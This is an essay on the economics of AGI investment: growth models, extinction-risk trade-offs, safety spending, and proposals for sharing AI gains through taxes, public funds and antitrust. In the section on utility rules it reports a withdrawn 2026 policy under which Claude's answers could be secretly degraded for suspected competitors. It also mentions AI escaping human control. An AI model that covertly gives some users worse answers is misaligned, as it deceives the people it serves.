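Investors have overestimated this share before. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) considered a hypothetical jump in "new economy" productivity growth in the late 1990s, from 5% to 15% a year. If companies had kept 90% of the gains, their value would have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in their share prices between 1995 and 2000. If they had kept 2.2%, it would have risen by only about $150 billion. Nordhaus blamed the bubble on this overestimate. The internet turned out to be enormously useful, but that didn't help people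 who had bought shares at the peak.

### Why timing matters so much to investors

A company can also be right about the benefits and still go bankrupt because they arrive late. Amodei explained the problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $10 billion. If revenue grew tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order the compute long before it knew whether revenue would grow that fast. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would reach only $250 billion, and a company that had committed to paying $1 trillion a year for compute would go bankrupt. Amodei said even $800 billion in revenue would be too little to prevent this.

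The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that $5 trillion of compute would be a bargain if it ran a country of geniuses. Amodei replied that the geniuses might come a year late. He also saw diminishing returns to research, since raising research's share of a company's compute from 50% to 70% would make the next model only about 1.4 times as large.

He offered a simple model of how developers could make money. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. That leaves a profit of $50 billion after paying for all the compute, including the half used for research. Developers lose money today, he argued, because each new model costs much more than the last, so they spend more than this year's income on next year's model. Once training budgets level off, developers should become profitable, because competition among only a few suppliers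 doesn't push margins to zero. This is plausible, but Goldstein and Salib's margin of 1% is also possible if the models become hard to tell apart.

Private returns can also exceed social returns. Suppose a company replaces an employee who earns $50,000 with an AI system that costs the company $30,000, and running the system uses $5,000 of resources. The employer gains $20,000 and the AI supplier $25,000. If the worker finds an equally productive job at the same pay, society gains the full $45,000. If the worker never works again, the worker loses $50,000 and society is $5,000 worse off, not counting the value of the worker's free time. The supplier earns the same in both cases, so high profits would not prove that AGI had benefited society.

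### How automation could speed up growth

An economy can quickly make more of every input to production except people. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, doubling a country's machines but not its workers raises output by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). If AI can do the workers' jobs, the country can double its labor too, and output doubles. It can then invest part of the extra output in more chips, which produce more output to invest. AI could also do research and find methods that raise output from the same inputs.

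In Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more compute. Research also makes chips and algorithms more efficient. The model calculates how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, which is 24% of world output and about 25 times the industry's capital expenditure in 2026. Their intuition starts from the wages of workers worldwide, which total about $50 trillion a year. If automating all of that work were worth as much as the wages, spending $25 trillion would pay for itself by bringing full automation forward by six months.

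The model also predicts growth of over 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho tested it by assuming that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, developers ignored most of the benefits their research brought to others, and workers could not change jobs. It still produced 12% growth when AI had automated 40% of tasks. Investors' uncertainty and the benefits developers ignored together lowered the best level of investment only to about 15% of world output.

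These results depend on some very favourable assumptions. The model, announced in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), assumes that enough compute can eventually automate every task and that AI needs no robots for physical work. A benevolent planner decides all investment, so developers do not compete and nobody has to worry about keeping a share of the gains. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called some of its cost assumptions controversial but valued it as a starting point for debate. The model is best read as evidence that the social return could be huge if AI can automate nearly everything, but it provides very little evidence about whether $25 trillion would have been a sensible investment.

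### Weak links

Much of the disagreement about growth comes from how well an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, economists at Stanford, call tasks that are still slow "weak links", because they hold back everything that depends on them. If AI did a share s of the economy's work (measured by cost) in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed, output would multiply by

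(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so a low value means strong bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while GATE's default setting is equivalent to about 0.61. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of US output.

| σ | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of the economy) | Unlimited work in 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|
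| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | output × 1.2 | output × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | output × 1.5 | output × 20 |
| 0.61 (GATE) | output × 1.9 | output × 100 |

If bottlenecks are strong, even infinitely productive AGI would raise output by less than a fifth until robots or better-equipped workers made physical work more productive. Automating software alone would add at most 2% to output if σ is 0.5 or lower, because software is about 2% of GDP. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year throughout that period, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

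Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation would feed back into research. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulations are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks employers had automated in the past, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come sooner than even the fast case assumes, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

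Daron Acemoglu's estimate is lower still. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect within ten years, about 5%, by the average cost saving on them, about 15%. This gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's forecast is for AI like that of 2024 and does not apply to AGI, which would affect far more than 5% of tasks.

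A worldwide gain of 0.7%, Acemoglu's figure, would be worth about $800 billion a year. The industry must earn $1.3 trillion a year if it keeps investing $1 trillion annually, so the spending would not pay off even counting gains to everyone, not just the industry. Under Aghion and Bunel's estimate, the gain would reach about $8 trillion a year after a decade and easily cover the cost.

If AGI arrived, it would pass the social test even in the weak-links model. An 18% rise in output, the figure Jones and Tonetti give for unlimited cognitive work, would be worth about $20 trillion a year if it applied worldwide. An investment of $1 trillion, which costs $264 billion a year, would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of having AGI during those five years by just 1.3 percentage points. The 18% figure is optimistic, because no real system would be infinitely productive. But the investment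 would still be worthwhile under much less favourable assumptions, as long as AGI does no serious harm.

### What AI has delivered so far

Revenue gives a minimum for the benefits, because customers rarely keep paying more for something than they think it is worth. Surveys suggest that consumers gain much more than they pay. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to US consumers in 2024, while the producers' US revenue was about $7 billion. People often misjudge what they would pay or accept, so the exact figure is doubtful, but a ratio of roughly fourteen to one would be hard to explain by such errors alone. It also fits Nordhaus's finding that producers keep only a small part of the gain.

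The evidence on productivity is more modest. In a study of about 5,200 customer-support agents, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish research, chatbot users saved only about 3% of their working time. If everyone in cognitive jobs saved that much and used the time productively, US output would still rise by about 1%, or $300 billion a year. But in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on their firm's productivity, so most of the potential gain had not reached company accounts.

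In science, the clearest success is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The best-measured acceleration is in AI research, where METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This faster improvement benefits the public only when the better models do something useful. Medicine will take longer because a newly discovered drug still has to be tested, approved and manufactured. Amodei said in the podcast that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, which he considers fast.

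Existing AI is clearly useful, and its social return is probably well above its private return. But these studies cover tools that help people with their work, so they provide little evidence on how much AGI would be worth.

### How much risk would the benefits justify?

Some researchers fear that AI more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Even a tiny probability of that would represent an expected loss greater than the cost of the equipment. US regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, a 0.03% risk of death for 340 million Americans is equivalent to a loss of about $1 trillion.

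Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by g each year it runs and has a probability δ of ending humanity each year. Society should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ δ

The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. To illustrate the trade-off, Jones uses made-up values of 10% for g and 1% for δ, so the right side is 10. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and at some point further growth is no longer worth the danger.

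When that happens depends on how quickly the well-being from additional consumption declines, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold (e⁴) before the ratio reaches 10. This takes 40 years, with a 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three, chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the cumulative risk is 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a 2% risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, so society should not use the AI at all.

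A second version replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would still be worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
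| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most economic research uses values of γ above 1. Well-being then has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe. Longer lives change the result much more, because a lower death rate offsets the danger of dying in a catastrophe. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200, and a risk of more than one in four would be acceptable in Jones's model.

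There are good reasons not to act on this alarming conclusion. The model compares using AI now with never using it, but society could also wait and make it safer. Jones says that delay may be the best choice while the risk is still falling. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, by Tom Houlden, also finds cases in which a pause is best, and shows that growth available without AI weakens the argument for taking large risks. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse.

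Weak links also make the trade-off less attractive. Jones argued in 2026 that they delay the benefits but may bring the dangers forward. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do little for a hospital short of nurses, but a criminal could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### How much should society spend on safety?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US output per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how much the money reduced the risk. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, 1% is more than $300 billion a year, roughly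 a third of the world's capital expenditure on AI.

Jones points to Covid as a precedent. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes. The argument is weakest on effectiveness, because nobody knows how far another billion dollars of safety research would reduce the danger, and the field could not absorb $300 billion next year. But the calculation suggests that an AGI budget that leaves little for safety is badly balanced, even for people who care only about those alive today.

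### Would it be cheaper to wait?

The cost of using AI at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, according to *Three Observations*. If training costs fell as fast, a run that costs $1 trillion today would cost $100 billion next year, so waiting would save $900 billion. But society would lose a year of benefits. If AGI added 1% to world output, those benefits would be worth about $1.15 trillion, more than waiting would save. Costs also fall partly because developers spend so much on research, so they would fall more slowly if everyone waited.

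The argument for waiting is much stronger when it includes safety. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives on average. If a year's delay reduced the risk by that much, it would save more lives than AGI could save in that year by preventing all of the roughly 60 million deaths. A delay would reduce the risk only if developers used the time to make AI safer.

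### Spending to get there first

Competing developers repeat much of the same research, which GATE's planner would avoid. Suppose one company will build AGI in January 2030, and a rival can build it two months earlier by spending another $400 billion. If AGI is worth $1.2 trillion a year to society, having it two months earlier adds $200 billion. But the rival might win most of the market, which could be worth much more than $400 billion to its owners. The additional spending would then be profitable for the rival but wasteful for society.

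Patel raised this pressure when Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more than $300 billion. Patel said there would be more to gain if a competitor was buying a trillion. Some duplication is still worth paying for, because rivals lower prices and make it harder for a single company to control AGI. But the size of current budgets is poor evidence of AGI's value to society, since companies would spend heavily to be first even if that brought the public very little.

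### Other uses for the money

The 10% return in the break-even calculation already covers what investors could earn elsewhere. Society should demand a higher return, because other research has large benefits too. If an average dollar invested in innovation produces at least $4 in social benefits, a dollar spent on AI has to produce more than that to be the best use of the money. A trillion dollars could instead fund the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research, for about 20 years.

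However, if investors stopped financing data centres, most of the money would go into other companies, property or government bonds rather than medical research. The comparison with public research matters more when governments pay for AI through tax credits or guarantees, because legislators can choose to fund research instead.

### When the losers get none of the gains

Economists often call a project worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they pay that compensation. AGI could pass this test easily and still leave millions of people worse off. Displaced workers would lose their salaries, while much of the gain would go to customers and the owners of compute. The workers would also benefit as customers, from cheaper services and new medicines, but this may not make up for a lost career.

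It is even harder to compensate people for the danger of extinction, which would fall on everyone, including people who own no shares in AI companies and live in countries that have no say over them. Jones notes that poor people might accept a larger risk than rich people, because additional consumption is worth more to them and a year of life is worth less relative to what they consume. But in his model, people who expected neither to become richer nor to live longer would have no reason to accept any risk.

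## Could sharing the gains or the control answer the objections?

Paying half an average full-time salary to everyone in the 61 million American jobs most exposed to AGI would cost about $2.4 trillion a year. If AGI raised US output by Jones and Tonetti's 18%, the gain would be about $5.5 trillion. The winners could therefore compensate the losers and keep more than half of the gain. But no current law would make them pay this compensation, and most of the schemes that politicians and AI companies proposed in 2025 and 2026 would move much less money. Compensation also wouldn't satisfy people who object to the power of AI companies, so some proposals would share control as well.

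### Who would pay, and when

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | If AI companies earn little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | companies that signed it | whoever the clause names | profits above a very high threshold | it pays nothing |
| Tax on AI services | customers, through higher prices | the government | each sale | it still collects a share of sales |
| Tax on compute | owners of chips | the government | owning or using chips | it still collects, which could ruin weak companies |
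| Higher taxes on capital | shareholders and profitable companies | the government | profits, dividends and share sales | AI companies pay little, others still pay |
| Public fund | shareholders who give up stock, or taxpayers who buy it | citizens | a date set by law | dividends shrink |
| Basic income | whoever pays the tax behind it | every resident | nothing except residence | the cost stays the same |

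A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for profits above a level such as 1% of world output, which is now about $1.15 trillion a year. A company that promised 20% of its profits above that level would pay $170 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. No company's profits are anywhere near the threshold.

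Even if AGI transformed the economy, competition could keep each company's profits too low to trigger a windfall clause. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four companies each earn a profit of $100 billion on $10 trillion in sales. Each company's profit is 0.015% of world output, so a windfall clause would pay nothing. A public fund that owned half of each company would be entitled to $200 billion a year, while a 10% tax on their sales would raise up to $4 trillion. Schemes that take a share of profits collect the least when competition passes most of the gain on to customers.

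### Taxes on AI and on capital

Governments would need new revenue because they now rely heavily on taxing work. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when labour's share is 60%, but only 2.7% if that share falls to 9%. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing consumption instead, as long as people do most of the consuming. This could include a "token tax" on the AI output that households buy. They would exempt businesses, because a tax on AI used in production makes everything produced with it more expensive.

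A tax on compute would also discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save it for a later stage in which AI systems own much of the economy and use its output for their own purposes. They compare setting the tax to deciding how much to harvest from a growing stock. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. A 4% tax today would add $40 billion in its first year to the $264 billion that $1 trillion of equipment has to earn annually.

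Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that governments could enforce token taxes with the methods they are developing to monitor compute. A tax on sales would still miss a company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips, because there is no sale to tax. The revenue would also be small for now. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, and a 10% tax on it would raise $31 per American a year, or less if businesses were exempt. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to funding a basic income with a compute tax, arguing that the case for it relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

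Higher taxes on capital would reach shareholders directly. Economists distinguish the normal return, which investors need to invest at all, from rents, which are anything above it. Taxing rents does not discourage investment, but rents are hard to identify. For example, Anthropic's early investors made enormous gains, and part of those gains compensated them for the risk of losing everything. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would bring in roughly $14 billion a year.

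OpenAI supports some of these taxes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week at full pay. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Tech Policy Press criticizes the fund's "vague mechanisms".

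### A public stake in the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most detailed proposal in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, that gives the public half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying out 5% a year. That comes to $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million Americans.

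The fund would struggle to raise cash because most of the leading AI companies pay small dividends or none. It would have to sell shares to make most of its payments, and selling $350 billion of stock a year would mean selling more than four times as much as Anthropic did in its record share sale. Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but if share prices halved, the payments would halve too.

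A surprise tax on existing wealth does not discourage investment, because the investment has already happened. But Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical, since investors would fear another one. Under this bill that fear would be justified, because the tax would also apply to companies that cross the sales threshold later. Anyone who backed a new AI company would know that they would lose half their shares if it succeeded.

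Support for a public stake in AI companies extends well beyond the left. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own equity but could not support 50%. In Axios' *Trump* (2026), the president says a small public stake "would be a beautiful thing". By July OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the government, which it hoped other developers would match. OpenAI was seeking a $1 trillion valuation, according to The Financial Express, which would make the stake worth $50 billion. Paying out 5% of that amount each year would give each American about $7 annually.

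The government acquired its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law, but a deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances only slightly, because Trump could veto it.

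All these funds would leave out foreigners. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American model would get nothing from an American fund. A tax on sales would handle this better, because each country could tax what its own residents buy.

### What Alaska's fund has paid

Alaska has run a scheme of this kind for more than forty years. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, which invests the money in shares, bonds and other assets around the world. The fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

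The first dividend was $1,000, and so was the 2025 dividend, which buys about a third as much. Payments have ranged from $331 in 1984 to more than $3,000 in 2022, so families cannot plan around them. They are small even though the fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, or about $110,000 per resident. A national fund of the same size per person would need $37 trillion, more than five times what Sanders expects to raise.

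The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017 because the legislature and the governor decide the payment every year. Since 2018 the fund has also paid for much of the state budget, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and the police.

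Oil income is also easier to share than AI income. Alaska owns the oil fields, so companies have to pay the state for the oil, while an AI developer can move much of its business elsewhere. But Alaska's fund avoids one weakness of the Sanders plan because it invests in thousands of companies. If competition among developers passed most of the gains from AGI to their business customers, a broad fund would own shares in some of those customers too.

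### Waiting for unemployment to rise

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American would cost $4.1 trillion a year, about 13% of GDP. Researchers at the nonprofit OpenResearch, which Altman helped fund, paid 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. The reduction was modest, but the recipients knew that the payments would end and that jobs were available.

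Anthropic would introduce help in stages. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collected ideas from outside experts, including token taxes, public funds and assistance for displaced workers at about $700 million a year. If AI has reduced US employment by 100,000 to one million jobs so far, that budget would provide between $7,000 and $700 per lost job. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June links its proposals to the unemployment rate:

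| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | investment accounts for all, partly funded with AI companies' shares; insurance against lower wages |
| About 10% | longer unemployment benefits; rules that slow the pace of displacement |
| Above past peaks | perhaps a basic income, public funds and new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for a policy response to the kind of damage AI has done so far. It can fall while employers cut jobs, as it did in November 2026, and graduates who go back to university after failing to find work may not count as unemployed. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labour-force participation and labour's share of income, but does not say what level of any of them should trigger a response. The company says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", though it does not yet advocate any specific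 tax for the worst case.

### Antitrust and utility rules

None of these payments would limit what a powerful developer could do. Antitrust law could do so by blocking mergers, banning exclusive contracts or breaking up companies, but it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge decided on remedies in September 2025 and refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The leading AI developer could change several times in five years.

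Breaking up a developer would also shrink its lead. If two successors each got half of its compute and methods kept improving at the older estimated rate, each would be about three months behind where the original company would have been. Separating cloud computing from model development would avoid this, as long as the developer could still rent the chips. It would also stop cloud companies from favouring their own models over those of rivals who rent from them.

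Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, both legal scholars, suggest treating AI more like electricity or railways. As Goldstein and Salib summarise their proposals, the government could regulate AI companies' prices and products, finance competitors, build a public alternative, or require "cooperative governance" that distributes profits to users. Utility regulators typically set prices so that

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + permitted return × remaining capital

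Cost-based regulation works well for power lines, which last for decades, but an AI regulator would have to decide which experiments count as costs. If it allowed only final training runs, developers could not recover what they spent on roughly nine-tenths of their research compute. If it allowed every experiment, they would have little reason to avoid waste.

Goldstein and Salib object that price regulation would be a disaster for innovation. Even the best researchers disagree about how to improve AI, which means many companies need to place large bets, most of which will fail. Some market power helps fund these bets, and it soon erodes as competitors catch up. They would also postpone profit-sharing, since developers currently reinvest everything they earn. They think the best response for now, even to a natural monopoly, might be to do nothing.

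This is a strong argument against price controls, but it does not address concerns about power. A handful of people could control the best models even if prices were low and innovation was rapid. Some critics, and even some developers, think AI is advancing too fast, and they would not see slower innovation as a drawback.

Utilities usually must also serve all customers on equal terms. This duty would be easier to apply to AI than price controls, and it could have banned a policy that Anthropic adopted in 2026. The policy could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models, as Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic withdrew it after researchers protested. Developers would still need exceptions for dangerous requests and some protection against copying.

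### Public computing

Governments could also give researchers and smaller companies an alternative to the leading developers. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion), according to Xinhua. At the prices Epoch AI gives, that would buy a little over 0.9 gigawatts of capacity, about as much as the largest American site already has. In 2023, a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to give academics access to computing and data.

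The table compares these plans with the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. It also includes the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law across the economy.

| Public programme | Total cost | Yearly cost | Share of OpenAI's compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| European gigafactories | about $35 billion to build | about $8 billion, including operation | 16% |
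| National AI Research Resource, as proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | $0.43 billion | 0.9% |
| Federal Trade Commission | – | about $0.4 billion | 0.8% |

Konwinski wants something larger, a "research commons" in which universities, companies and governments share frontier-scale computing. He gives no budget and accepts that it would not match the largest private developers. With a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would cost about $5 billion a year and trail the frontier by about ten months if its methods were equally good. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public competitor would achieve much, because it would have to bid for the same chips and for researchers whom Meta has reportedly offered $100 million. They would still support a state laboratory with a specific goal that companies neglect.

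A publicly funded commons that is ten months behind the leader can train people who don't depend on the leader for their careers and who can check the leader's claims about its models, since testing a model costs far less than building one. That is probably the best use of public money here, though a commons that far behind can't stop the leader from gaining power.

### Is it safe to spread capability?

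A group with a powerful model could use it to develop weapons or attack computer networks, so having more independent developers creates more chances for something to go wrong. Korinek and Vipra warned that releasing very capable models openly might eventually become dangerous. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and its developer can't take it back.

Konwinski takes these dangers seriously but rejects the conclusion that a few companies should control access. He argues that aviation and medicine became safer because many people could look for mistakes and criticise them openly. The comparison is only partly convincing, because publishing a flaw in a model's safeguards might help someone exploit it, while publishing the cause of a plane crash doesn't help anyone cause another.

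A public data centre can offer computing power without releasing its models to the public. It can check who its users are, record what they run and keep the strongest models on its own machines. Outside researchers could then study a frontier model without being able to copy it. The centre's managers would decide who gets access, so this would move control from companies to officials more than it would spread it.

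### Can money replace work or influence?

The proposed payments are too small to replace lost salaries. Sanders's $1,029 is about 1.3% of average full-time earnings. Larger payments would satisfy some people. The West Coast dockworkers accepted machines in return for compensation, but they negotiated while employers still needed them, and they kept their union.

Jacobs found that many people value their jobs for more than the pay. Anthropic concedes that financial support is "not sufficient" and wants governments to pay for more jobs in teaching and care. These jobs would provide company and a purpose, though some displaced workers, such as lawyers, might not want these jobs.

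Money is even less help to people who fear losing influence. A citizen who lives on a government cheque has an income but depends more on whoever sends it. Sanders tries to address this by giving the fund voting shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use them to block harmful decisions. With half the votes, the commission could stop Anthropic's founders from deciding alone, though a 5% stake would be too small for that.

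But public ownership would make the government both an owner and a regulator of the same companies. Axios notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have its own interest in whether to restrict a new model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public ownership partly as insurance against regulation. A president with friendly commissioners would also gain influence over the developers, which could make a coup easier. A fund that held only non-voting shares, alongside an independent regulator, would avoid most of this problem.

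### Would a promise to share bind anyone?

OpenAI once made a promise much like a windfall clause. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped what investors could earn and pledged everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Korinek and Vipra report that the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion was a hundred times the investment. If that stake had earned $500 billion, Microsoft would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit received $400 billion.

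The promise lasted six years. In October 2024, after raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI committed to changing its structure. A year later it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit got about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit is better off than before if OpenAI does moderately well, but it probably gave up a great deal if AGI makes its owners extremely rich, which is the case the cap was meant for.

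The promise had some value because OpenAI could not change the terms alone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets, and they got something for the public. A windfall clause that only the company could enforce would have given the public much less.

Alaska's experience is similar. Politicians cut the dividend when money was short, but they could not spend the principal without a constitutional amendment and a popular vote. Shares that a company hands over now are therefore worth more than a promise to share profits later, when the sums could be large enough to pay for any lawsuit or lobbying campaign to escape it. Developers also have more reason to agree while they still need permits, power lines and political goodwill.

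Even ownership depends on a government that respects it. A public fund is safe as long as voters can remove politicians who raid it and courts can enforce its rules. A government that could use AGI to do without its citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to respect their property. Sharing the gains would then depend on whether people had kept enough political power to defend their share.
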